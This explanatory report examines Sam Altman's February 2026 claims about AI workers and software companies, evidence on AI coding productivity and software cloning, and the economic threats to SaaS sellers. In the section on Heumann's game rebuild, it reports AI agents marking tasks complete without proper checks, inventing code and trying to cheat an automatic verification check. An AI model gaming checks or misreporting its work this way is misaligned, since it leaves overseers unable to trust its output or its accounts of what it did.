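# Sam Altman's February 2026 claims about software companies and AI workers

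## What did Altman say in February 2026?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and sells AI models and tools to consumers and businesses. In February 2026 he made three public claims about how such tools would affect other companies. He said that firms slow to adopt AI workers would be at "a huge disadvantage", that "every company is an API company now", and that cheap software would be "quite bad for some software companies". He made each claim on a different occasion, with qualifications that many headlines left out.

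The claims involve a few technical terms, which a dental practice can illustrate. The practice books appointments with a program that it opens in a web browser and pays for by the month. The program runs on the seller's computers, an arrangement called software as a service, or SaaS. When a patient books, the program sends a text-message reminder by passing a request to a phone company's program. It uses an API (application programming interface), a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another without a person clicking through screens. The patient files sit in a system of record, the software that holds an organisation's authoritative data. If a sticky note at reception gives a different date of birth, staff go by the file.

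An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code, calling APIs or operating a browser. If a receptionist at a medical practice asks an agent to fill a cancelled appointment, it might look through the waiting list, write to several patients and book the first who replies. If the practice gives the agent that job permanently, with its own login and a rule against opening medical notes, the agent becomes an AI worker.

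### AI workers: the Cisco AI Summit, 3 February

Altman made the earliest of the claims in San Francisco, at a summit for business leaders held by the network-equipment maker Cisco. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, interviewed him. Much of their talk was about the gap between what AI could already do and how much of it companies were using, which Altman calls the "capability overhang". According to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026), a summary of the session, Patel asked whether companies were absorbing the technology more slowly than Altman had expected. Altman said yes, and that he had probably just been "naive".

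Altman made his remark about AI workers in this part of the conversation, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible* quotes it most fully. After saying "I don't want to make it too dramatic of a prediction," Altman said that companies "not set up to be able to adopt, let's call them AI co-workers", and to do so "very quickly", "will be at a huge disadvantage". TechRadar's *Companies that are not set up to quickly adopt AI workers* has a shorter version that says "AI workers" instead of "AI co-workers" and omits the opening caution. But it includes a warning, missing from PYMNTS, that adoption would take "a lot of work and some risk".

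Altman almost certainly said "AI co-workers". Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026), published the same day, has the same "let's call them", and Cisco's own recap also prints "AI coworkers". TechRadar's quotations from the session are loose elsewhere too. In its version, Altman praises OpenAI for "an incredible job" of bringing ideas together, but in Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*, a partial machine transcript, he praises OpenClaw, an open-source agent that came from outside OpenAI. The choice of noun matters little, since "let's call them" sounds as if he was still looking for a label.

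"Set up" matters more, and the rest of the session makes it fairly clear that Altman meant permissions and security. Companies built their access rules for people who make one request at a time, and those rules don't suit an agent that watches continuously and acts across many systems. He thought this required a new way of controlling access to data, and that nobody had a great answer yet. When he installed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he resolved never to give it unchecked control of his computer, but he gave in after about two hours. Other people then persuaded him that this was unwise, and he ended up with two laptops. Using a separate computer will not solve the harder version of this problem faced by an insurer with millions of customer files.

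He had put the claim more strongly a week earlier. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that he told developers in late January that companies which do not adopt AI aggressively "will eventually just be outcompeted by a fully AI company", one without the "silly policies" that hold big firms back. At Cisco he said only that slow adopters would start from behind, and some of the policies he had called silly look a lot like the security questions he now described as unsolved. By May he was conceding that "no one has a playbook" for deploying the tools quickly and securely across a company (CommBank, *We try to think out loud*, 2026).

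### API companies: the TBPN interview, 5 February

Two days after the summit, Altman appeared on TBPN, a live online talk show about technology. The transcript in TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026) places the API remark about twelve minutes into this appearance, although some posts place it at the Cisco summit. A host had asked whether software was dead. Altman replied that it was different but "definitely not dead". He said people would change how they create software and how much of it they have written afresh each time they need it. He expected both more sell-offs of SaaS shares and "big booms in software".

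The famous line, "every company is an API company now, whether they want to be or not", came from someone else. Altman said it was something "someone said to me" that had stuck in his mind most in recent weeks. He agreed with it, but repeating a phrase is a little different from making a forecast.

The reason he gave is unclear. The machine transcript has agents being able to "write a scene", which makes no sense, and a host interrupted at that point. The Decoder's *Sam Altman predicts AI agents will integrate any service they want* takes him to mean that agents will write their own code to reach a service even if it has no official API. That interpretation fits "whether they want to be or not" and is probably right. An agent could then book a slot at the dental practice even if neither the practice nor the seller of its booking program had planned for agents to use it.

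The Decoder adds that companies will have no say in the matter, but Altman's next few sentences were gentler. The day before, the hosts had interviewed Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive. He had accepted that Uber's advertising business might suffer if people ordered cars through ChatGPT, but thought Uber should let customers use whichever agent they liked. Altman called this "the right take". He looked forward to agents that would "pay other services", and said that people would still have to work out new business models and how to share the revenue. This suggests that a company that became an API company against its will might still get paid.

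When a host pressed him, Altman gave an equally mixed view of SaaS companies. He said some would be "incredibly valuable" but others felt like "a thinner layer", by which he seems to have meant software that adds little beyond a convenient screen over data or functions held elsewhere. He had recently talked to a group of SaaS companies and found them fairly excited. By his account, they argued that other people can now write software instantly, but so can they, and they already have a good system of record. He thought this argument was reasonable.

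Ten days later, Deep News published *Altman Proclaims "SaaS is Dead"*. The article cites the Cisco talk, but none of the fuller accounts of that talk contains the phrase, and Altman had said nearly the opposite on TBPN. The article also attributes AI Defense, a Cisco product, to OpenAI.

### Software companies: New Delhi, 19 February

Altman made the remaining claim to reporters at the India AI Impact Summit. Software shares had fallen sharply by then. Digital India's *Industry Leaders Discuss Impact of AI Agents on SaaS and Enterprise Services* describes a panel at the summit where the heads of three large Indian IT firms and of Salesforce's Indian business debated whether agents were disrupting SaaS.

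Altman's words come from a story by the Press Trust of India, a news agency, which two outlets carried in slightly different forms. Both versions start in the middle of his answer and omit the question. In Telangana Today's *AI will reshape software industry, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026), he says that "people overreact, both positively and negatively". NewsDrum's version is "overreact with positive and negative", which is likely closer to what he said, since editors more often tidy quotations than make them clumsier. In both versions, Altman then said it was "totally true" that creating software had become far easier. He was sure this would be "quite bad for some software companies", but added that "a lot of software companies have a value proposition that is quite different".

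Headlines rarely included that last clause. For example, *Sam Altman* (Çıtak, 2026) quoted the whole passage, but its headline kept only "quite bad". Omitting the clause makes a remark about two kinds of company read as a warning about the industry.

A value proposition is what a customer is really paying for, and Altman does not explain in the printed remarks what a "different" one would be. On TBPN, the example of one was a system of record. In January he had told founders to look for products that customers find hard to leave, strong distribution, and integrations that rivals cannot easily copy. He had also warned that features too close to what the models can do might not survive the next release. So in his view, a company is in trouble if its customers pay mainly for code, but may be fine if they pay it to keep their accounts or staff records safe and correct.

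This is a weak prediction. "Some software companies" could mean five or five thousand, and a single failure clearly caused by cheap code would make it true. To learn something from it, readers would need to know how many companies would fail and what kind.

### How the claims fit together

All three claims start from AI models having become good at writing code and using computers. If code is cheap to produce, a company that sells little else loses its protection, because rivals or even its own customers can build a substitute. AI agents that write code can also operate other people's software, so software gains a new kind of user that doesn't need a well-designed screen. Companies that buy software now have to decide what these agents may see and do, and the claim about AI workers concerns that decision.

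At the Cisco summit, Altman said he would love an agent to handle Slack, the office messaging program, for him. His agent could already open the web version and read his threads, but this marked them all as read, so he lost track of what he still had to answer. Slack is designed for one person per account. Altman wondered whether AIs might need accounts of their own. That would be a change for Slack's maker and for every company that has to decide what those accounts can open.

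Some of the claims could still prove true and others false, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. Agents might become the heaviest users of business software and make its sellers richer, if the sellers find a way to charge for them. Code might get very cheap while most companies keep agents away from anything important.

### OpenAI's commercial interest

Each of these claims is also a reason to buy something from OpenAI. The company released a desktop app for Codex on 2 February, the day before the Cisco summit. On the morning of the TBPN interview, it released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage agents. Two days before Frontier's release, Altman had told the Cisco audience that businesses wanted an "AI cloud subscription", with an AI company handling security and access to data while the businesses ran many agents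 on top. That is close to a description of Frontier. Cisco, which hosted him, was also a customer. It was a design partner for Codex and was piloting Frontier.

On the day Altman spoke to reporters in New Delhi, OpenAI announced a deal with the Indian conglomerate Tata, which planned to give ChatGPT Enterprise to hundreds of thousands of employees at its IT firm, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). Business Today's *India will be one of the biggest markets for AI* (2026) reported that TCS also intended to standardise its software development on Codex and that OpenAI would rent data-centre capacity from TCS. According to Çıtak, business customers brought in about 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the time, and the company wanted to raise that share to 50 percent.

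This gives Altman a motive to exaggerate, especially about urgency, and "very quickly" is the part of the Cisco remark most likely to help sales. But he also has a motive to reassure software companies. Oracle and Intuit were among Frontier's first customers, and telling customers that they are doomed is a bad way to sell to them. Some of them also fear that OpenAI will take over their business. That spring Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, asked Altman about this on stage. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Altman answers that some AI labs do want to take over the software sector but OpenAI does not, and that he would be happy for OpenAI to remain a low-margin supplier of infrastructure. OpenAI's interest in sales may therefore explain the reassuring half of the New Delhi remark as much as the alarming half.

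Altman's financial interest doesn't make his claims false, and he can see how thousands of companies use agents, which few outsiders can. His critics have financial interests too. At the same Cisco summit, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in software companies, agreed that software is becoming cheaper to build but drew the opposite conclusion, that there will be more SaaS. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave very few opinions in this debate. It is better to check the claims against what has since happened to software companies and to the businesses that use agents.

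## How much easier has AI made it to write and copy software?

All three claims depend on software having become much easier to create. The evidence by December 2026 firmly supports this for the first version of a program, and is strongest when there is a finished program to copy. But companies keep paying for software for years after it is written, and there is much less evidence that AI has reduced those later costs.

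### How a coding agent works

A coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code consists of an AI model and an ordinary program that can open files and run commands. The model only reads and writes text. When it writes a request to open a file, the program opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model reads next. A long task may take hundreds of these exchanges.

Suppose the company behind the dental practice's booking program wants the program to stop reminding patients who have already confirmed. The agent searches the code for the word "reminder" and reads the files it finds. It writes a short plan and edits the lines that determine who gets a reminder. Then it runs the project's tests, small programs that each check one thing the software should do. One might fail because patients who confirmed and later moved their appointment no longer get a reminder. The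 agent reads the error, corrects the code and runs the tests again. When they all pass, it gives the change to a person to review.

Without that test, the agent would probably have handed over a program that looked finished but left some patients out.

Long jobs bring another problem, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. When the space fills up, the agent replaces the older text with a summary. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of managing a team of agents that rebuilt a video game. Heumann had them summarise when the space was 42 percent full instead of the usual 90 percent, which saved money and cleared out material they no longer needed. When left alone, the agents still left work half-finished and sometimes marked tasks as complete without checking properly. An automatic hourly reminder to reread their instructions mostly fixed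 this.

### Trials and benchmarks

In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a well-known randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19 percent longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Models have improved so much since then that there is no reason to expect the same slowdown today, but this mistake is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

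METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) explained in February that this probably made the measured benefit too small. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that some participants held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on each task is no longer a good measure of how fast they work. METR still concluded that newer models bring "material acceleration", but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

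*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates that AI made work 6 percent faster across the whole sample. The estimate was 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. These estimates are almost certainly too low for late 2026, because the models were a year older and the keenest users refused to take part. But the refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers in the earlier trial also thought well of tools that were slowing them down.

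*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, looks at research tasks that staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46 percent of these tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and they probably chose harder ones as the agents improved. If so, the real improvement is more than a doubling. The researchers presumably also keep work they don't expect an agent to manage, so 46 percent is not the share of their whole job that an agent could do. The help is also expensive, with the median researcher using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

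METR published an assessment of Anthropic in the same month, based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is only indirect evidence of how much AI helps ordinary programmers, but much of AI research is programming.

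A model can also finish a task without doing it well. Older benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, generally measured only whether a model's code passed the tests. In February, OpenAI said that one of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, was no longer useful because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test from Cognition, a company that makes coding tools. The benchmark measures whether a maintainer, the person who looks after a project, would merge an AI agent's change into its code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a copy of a real open-source project and one reported problem, and works on it alone. Hidden tests and a list of criteria written by a maintainer then check that the change behaves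 correctly, doesn't break anything that used to work, and follows the project's conventions.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of hard coding problems, on 27 October. In Anthropic's November comparison, the best score was 49.1 percent, for Anthropic's own model Claude Fable 5.2. That means roughly half of the changes would need more work before a maintainer accepted them. Models surely do better on everyday changes, but a company that accepted everything the best available model wrote would still regularly accept work that an expert would have sent back.

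### Why copying suits agents

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the machine code that computers run. Companies often sell only the machine code. Decompiling a program means working backwards from the machine code to source code that does the same thing. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz points out in *Recreating Adobe* (2026), which is mainly about copyright, that compilation discards the programmers' comments and the program's structure. Anyone who decompiles a program therefore has to work out what each piece was for.

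Fans of old video games used to reverse-engineer them by hand, to run them on newer machines or to modify them. On 15 October, decomp.dev, a website that hosted their tools and tracked their progress, announced that it was closing. The site's pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, explained that a moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years, but AI had sped the work up so much that Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects people were leading and which they had left to AI (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

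Agents do well at decompiling games because they can check their work against the original program. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that most of the recent game projects aim for a "matching" decompilation, meaning that the rebuilt code, given the original compiler and settings, should compile to an exact, byte-for-byte copy of the released game. An agent can rebuild one small piece, compile it, compare it with the original and try again for hours without needing a person to judge the result. But volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games in the headlines, and AI's part was largely to finish the work.

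Heumann learned how much the answer key matters when he started rebuilding the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* without one. Three agents rebuilt the code while a fourth reviewed it, and after a month they had covered about 80 percent of the game. The rebuilt game started up, showed its menu and loaded maps.

The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. In one place they replaced a simple memory access with a method that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let a lot of this through because the other agents had justified their changes in comments, which it accepted without checking against the original.

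Heumann then added an automatic check. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the agents at first tried to cheat it. By October they had rebuilt 99 percent of the game's functions, the small units that make up a program, and 83 percent of the functions matched the original exactly. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or more than $200,000 without them, presumably at pay-as-you-go prices. The gap suggests AI companies were giving heavy subscribers a very large discount. If they stop, copying a large program will cost much more than it did this autumn.

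AI models are quickly getting better at reverse-engineering software, a skill that helps in copying it. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests how well models understand compiled programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88 percent of the challenges on its first attempt, compared with 55.9 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges use private programs, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

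The best-known copies of commercial software came from Brandon Thomas, a software engineer who was fed up with Adobe's subscription costs and cancellation fees. In early October he released free versions of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop and Premiere, under the name ArtCraft, and he soon added versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. He used Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out only on 22 September. He describes the Adobe versions as "clean-room" work, meaning that he built them from public specifications and from watching how Adobe's programs behave, without copying their code. Guadamuz cautions that nobody outside the project yet knows how much of the code Claude wrote, or whether the clean-room claim will stand up.

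Even with this method, an agent can check part of its work. Adobe publishes the specification of Photoshop's file format, so the agent can open a file, save it again and see whether anything has changed. ArtCraft advertises that its *PhotoCraft* leaves 134 of 135 real-world files unchanged in this test. The agent can't check in the same way whether a program is pleasant to work in or has everything a professional needs.

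People who tried the clones were impressed but found limitations. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* says they are easy to install and take up around 50 megabytes each, compared with several gigabytes for Adobe's programs, but judges that they can't yet replace Photoshop or Premiere. Thomas doesn't claim that they can. In *ArtCraft review*, Popular AI (2026) got real image editing done, but also found missing professional features, trouble exchanging files with other programs, and workflows that "look finished until you push them beyond a simple demo". The trouble with files is odd given ArtCraft's nearly perfect score, but perhaps a program can return a file unchanged without being able to edit everything in it.

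Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that he keeps hearing from software engineers that SaaS is dying as a business model. The clones are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Photoshop and *Call of Duty* run on the customer's own computer, so a copier can examine the program itself. The dental practice's booking program runs on the seller's computers, and a copier sees only its screens and how they respond to clicks. An agent can imitate those, but it has to guess the rules behind them, such as what happens when two receptionists book the same slot at once.

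Someone copying a program also doesn't have to work out what it should do. Adobe spent decades finding out what photographers want, and Thomas could look at the menus. If the dental practice wants a program unlike any that exists, someone still has to work that out.

### Keeping software running

Technology commentator Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code is 25 to 35 percent of the work of developing software. The rest includes finding out what users need, testing, reviewing and fixing what breaks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most time a company can save by speeding up one part of a process. If writing code takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the original time. If *p* is 30 percent and writing code becomes twice as fast, the job takes 0.7 + 0.15, or 85 percent, of the original time.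 If writing code took no time, the job would still take 70 percent of the original time.

This is too pessimistic because it assumes that AI only helps write code. Agents can also write tests and trace errors. In OpenAI's November figures, they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves its models. Monitoring is a large part of maintaining software, so AI is clearly making some of that work easier. Changing a system that many people depend on seems much harder to delegate to agents.

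Reviewing code has become a larger part of the job because agents write it faster than people can read it. Heumann found that using another agent as the reviewer helps less than one might hope. The decomp.dev volunteers had a related problem. Encounter complained of "hostile forks", in which outsiders copied a half-finished project, used AI to complete it and rushed out a barely working version, while contributing almost nothing to the original. There were more game ports as a result, but the people most likely to maintain them became discouraged.

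Security upkeep has probably become more expensive. Clubic reported in November, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the year's count had passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of the flaws, but that share has held steady while the total doubled, so they now exploit twice as many. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

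These numbers show that anyone who runs software has more flaws to repair. They don't show that AI writes less secure software, since many of the flaws are presumably in code that people wrote long ago. Repair has not kept up. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck reviewed a public list of flaws that Anthropic's models had found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Hurried repairs also carry risks. After a string of outages in November, the US director of national intelligence blamed the one at the National Security Agency on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

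A seller of booking software can fix a flaw once for all its customers, but if the dental practice had an agent write a program for it, the practice would have to find and fix the flaws itself. Obscurity used to give home-made software some protection, because studying it was rarely worth an attacker's time. That protection is much weaker now that models can reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program at the first attempt.

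Other programs keep changing too. If the phone company changes its API, the practice's reminders will stop. An agent could probably fix the connection in minutes if someone notices the problem and has given it access. Someone also has to answer when the receptionist can't open the diary at eight in the morning.

Legal responsibility is even harder to hand to an agent. The practice will generally be responsible for its patients' data whichever program it uses, but an established seller can accept part of the liability in a contract. The makers of a free clone are unlikely to do that, and using the clone may lead to a copyright dispute. Guadamuz expects that lawsuits may follow. When he asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities, it replied that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training, which makes it harder to claim that a clone was written in a clean room.

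In March, Walled Culture wrote about developers who used AI to rewrite an open-source project and then released the result under a different licence. Its later article, *As predicted, it's happening*, takes the more radical view that this kind of rewriting will end copyright for all software. If so, the legal cost of copying will collapse too. Until courts have ruled on clones like Thomas's, a business that relies on one risks a ruling against it.

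It has therefore become much cheaper to produce a first version of a program, especially a copy of one that already works, and to make small changes to well-tested code. Testing and monitoring are getting cheaper more slowly. Reviewing is now a larger share of the work, and security repairs probably cost more in total than they did a year ago. Deciding what to build, supporting users and taking responsibility for failures still depend mostly on people. Altman was right about creating software, which was the only part of this work he discussed in New Delhi.

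## How could cheap code and AI agents hurt a software company?

Cheap code hurts a software company only if customers pay it less or it has to spend more to keep them. This could happen in five ways. Customers could build their own tools. Rivals could copy the product and sell it for less. Customers could keep the product but need fewer paid logins, or seats. An AI assistant could take over the company's contact with its users. AI laboratories could also sell products that compete with the company's own.

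Building and copying depend on cheap code, while the other three depend on agents that can use software, so those three could hurt even a company whose code nobody wants to copy.

### Customers build their own tools

During February's sell-off in software shares, CNBC reporters who couldn't code used Claude Code to copy the main features of Monday.com, a program for assigning and tracking work. They spent $5 to $15 on computing, according to The Biggish's *CNBC reporters clone Monday.com in under an hour using Claude Code*. That makes a subscription look like a waste of money, though it leaves out the cost of keeping the copy running for years.

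Suppose a company pays $120,000 a year for a program. Building its own would once have cost $500,000, plus $100,000 a year in upkeep. AI then cuts the cost of building to $50,000.

| | Building | Three years' upkeep | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the program | none | included | $360,000 |
| Build it without AI | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Build it with AI, same upkeep | $50,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 |
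| Build it with AI, half the upkeep | $50,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |

Making the program 90 percent cheaper to build brings the total to $10,000 below the subscription. The choice then depends on upkeep. Buying is cheaper again if upkeep rises by 4 percent, but the company saves $160,000 if agents can halve it. Agents are already making some upkeep cheaper, but the surge in newly discovered security flaws tends to raise its cost.

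A single failure on a busy morning would also wipe out a saving of $10,000. *The SaaS bloodbath*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an outage in critical software costs far more than the subscription, but accepts that the worry is justified for simple, nice-to-have programs. In *AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI aren’t killing SaaS*, Kahn (2026) argues that most large companies won't write their own systems for managing customers, staff or supplies, because a widget maker doesn't want to run such software even if AI does most of the work. This is probably right for the big core systems, but it is much less convincing for the dozens of small tools that a large company also rents.

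A customer can hurt the seller without building its own software. When building cost $800,000 over three years, the seller could in theory have charged about $267,000 a year before the customer had a financial reason to leave. That limit is now about $117,000, slightly less than the current price, and the customer can point this out when the contract comes up for renewal.

### New rivals copy the product

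A company that builds a program for itself pays for all the upkeep, while a start-up can spread that cost across its customers. With 20 customers, the $100,000 in upkeep comes to $5,000 each, so the start-up can charge far less than a seller asking $120,000. For most software, copying by rivals is therefore a bigger threat than customers building their own.

In *10 Years Building Vertical Software*, Bustamante (2026) describes this threat as both incumbent and challenger. He built Doctrine, a large European legal information service, and then Fintool, an AI research tool that competes with Bloomberg. Vertical software, which is made for one industry, used to need engineers who also understood that industry. Now someone who knows the industry can build a competitor in weeks. Bustamante expects a market with three established sellers to gain hundreds of rivals, and *LLM competition fragments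 markets from 3 incumbents to 300* quotes him as saying, "You go from 3 to 300." He thought investors in the February sell-off were right about the direction of the change but overestimated its speed. Investors pay for many years of future profit, so a share price can fall on the expectation of rivals long before any customer leaves.

In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), Altman describes, in September, meeting a man who had used GPT-5.6 to make a program and had sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. If each of them pays that, he takes in about $300,000 a year. Losing 50 customers would barely affect an established company, but 300 such sellers in one market would have 15,000 customers between them.

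It is hard to tell how much competition has grown. SaaStr's *The agent playbooks from Salesforce, Snowflake, Databricks, Harvey, Lovable and Monaco* puts the number of competitors in most software categories at two to a hundred times what it was, but such a wide range is more an impression than a measurement. Many of the newcomers presumably have few customers. They still have to find buyers, answer support calls and persuade cautious companies to trust an unknown seller, and AI has reduced the cost of that work much less than the cost of writing code.

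### Customers need fewer seats

Many business programs use seat-based pricing, where the customer pays for each person with a login. This worked well while growing companies also hired more people. If an agent does the work of several employees, the customer can cancel those employees' seats, even if the agent uses the program more heavily than they did. Milan Shetti, the chief executive of Rocket Software, told Fortune (2026) that companies with seat-based pricing had "taken a hit" for that reason. His own company has usage-based pricing, which charges for the amount of work done.

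Suppose a customer has 1,000 seats at $100 a month and cuts them to 600 after giving some of the work to agents. The seller's revenue falls from $1.2 million a year to $720,000. The seller then starts charging $0.50 for each action an agent takes in its program. The customer's agents take 960,000 actions a year, about ten per working day for each cancelled seat. The fees bring in $480,000, which returns revenue to $1.2 million.

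Profit does not recover, because the seller pays for each action. Suppose seats earn an 80 percent gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) and each action costs the seller $0.20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from seats | $1,200,000 | $720,000 |
| Revenue from agent actions | none | $480,000 |
| Total revenue | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
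| Gross profit from seats | $960,000 | $576,000 |
| Gross profit from agent actions | none | $288,000 |
| Total gross profit | $960,000 | $864,000 |

The seller has lost a tenth of its gross profit without losing any revenue. It would have to charge $0.60 per action, or halve the cost per action to $0.10, to earn the same gross profit as before. The example also makes the favorable assumption that the cost of serving people falls in proportion to the number of seats. If that cost does not fall at all, gross profit drops to $768,000.

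Investors could easily miss this because they often judge software companies by net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then. In this case it would be a reassuring 100 percent. Bain's *Why SaaS stocks have dropped* shows that this measure had already been slowing for some years, so a seller with weak retention today can't blame agents for all of it.

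The costs in the example are plausible. Liu (2026) explains in *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* that an extra user of ordinary software costs the seller very little, but that an agent may call an AI model several times, fetch data and use other tools for a single task, and sometimes a person has to check the result. In *AI and the Future of Software* (2026), a guide for software executives, the consulting firm BCG puts the gross margin of ordinary SaaS at 80 percent or more and advises companies to accept 50 to 60 percent on new AI products. It adds that products that need the most advanced models may never reach 80 percent. The data company Snowflake's product margin fell from 76 to 72.6 percent in a year while its sales grew quickly, and the company blamed part of the fall on AI work.

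Under usage-based pricing, customers pay for the actions agents take, so the seller also loses its revenue from unused seats. Kahn compares SaaS to a gym, whose best customers pay and never come. If 100 of the 1,000 seats in the example belong to people who never log in, the seller earns $120,000 a year from them for almost no work.

Sellers have begun to change their pricing anyway. Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, offers unlimited use of its agents for a fixed price, as well as plans that charge by conversation or by action. By February, ServiceNow was moving some of its agents to usage-based pricing, and Microsoft had added a usage charge to one of its products on top of the monthly fee per person. BCG recommends charging for both seats and usage for most valuable AI products. It finds that few sellers charge for outcomes, such as each customer complaint an agent resolves,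 though the idea gets a lot of attention. The fixed-price plan seems the riskiest for the seller, which pays for every extra action but earns nothing more from it.

### An AI assistant takes over the user

A receptionist at the dental practice might one day ask an AI assistant to move a patient to Thursday without opening the booking program. The practice still needs the program and pays for it, so at first its seller loses nothing. But the receptionist no longer sees the seller's ads for paid extras, and she has no favourite layout or shortcuts that she would hate to give up. If a cheaper program comes along, the practice can switch to it while the staff keep using the same assistant, and they might not notice the change.

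The company that runs the assistant could then recommend one booking program over another or ask for a share of the fee. Fortune (2026) describes the extreme version, in which separate apps disappear and a single model runs everything a company does.

OpenAI and Salesforce each published a picture of how this might turn out, with the other company as the cheap part. PoweredByAI's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff* compares them. In OpenAI's picture for its Frontier platform, OpenAI runs most of the layers and the systems of record sit unseen at the bottom. In Salesforce's picture, its own software fills most of the layers and the AI models are interchangeable engines at the bottom. An unnamed software executive told Liu that AI platforms lay the electric wiring and software companies make the light bulbs, but that both sides are still working out how to charge customers and divide the money.

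### AI laboratories sell competing products

AI laboratories can also compete directly for software companies' customers. The February sell-off followed Anthropic's release of add-ons that let its office agent, Claude Cowork, do sales, legal and data-analysis work. The add-ons did not replace the programs that hold a company's records. Kahn points out that Claude uses those programs, but that a customer with Cowork may see no reason to pay for Salesforce's or Microsoft's agents as well. That would hurt growth, because many software companies hope to make up for lost seats by selling agents to existing customers.

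A software company that builds agents often buys its models from a laboratory that also competes with it. In the pricing example, the $0.20 cost of each action would include the laboratory's price for the model, part of which is profit. The laboratory doesn't have to pay that profit when its own agent does the same work. The software company can look for a cheaper supplier or use cheap open models, but its rivals can do the same.

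BCG expects the AI laboratories to do best in general-purpose tools, such as chatbots and coding agents, and software companies to be better placed in systems of record and agents for particular industries. It thinks the first market could be worth $300 billion to $400 billion and the second $1 trillion to $2 trillion. BCG developed the model behind these figures with Google, which sells AI to both groups. The figures are guesses about a market that mostly doesn't exist yet. The division between general and specialised work is still sensible, because a laboratory that can make one very good assistant for everybody would have to learn hundreds of industries to replace every specialist program.

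### What protects a seller

Software companies have several defences, but each works only against some of the threats. The ratings below are rough.

| Defence | Customers build | Rivals copy | Fewer seats | Assistant takes over | Laboratories compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of record | Strong | Strong | None | Partial | Strong |
| Accumulated business rules | Partial | Strong | None | None | Partial |
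| Trust | Partial | Strong | None | Partial | Partial |
| Compliance | Strong | Strong | None | Partial | Partial |
| Network effects | Strong | Strong | None | Partial | Strong |
| Switching costs | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial |

A system of record is valuable because everyone in the company relies on the same version of the facts. No matter who made it, an agent that moves a patient's appointment has to record the change in a diary. The company that sells the diary software can therefore still charge for it, though perhaps less, even if no person looks at its screens.

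Accumulated business rules are the thousands of small decisions built into an old program. The booking program may have rules that a root canal needs 90 minutes and a nurse, and that a certain insurer won't pay for two check-ups within six months. A rival can copy the screens in an afternoon and still get these rules wrong. But in *LLMs selectively destroy vertical software moats*, Bustamante includes custom workflows among the defences that AI breaks down, because a person who knows the rules can write them out for a model in a week instead of paying engineers for years. He is probably right where someone knows the rules, but in many companies nobody does, because the people who asked for them left long ago.

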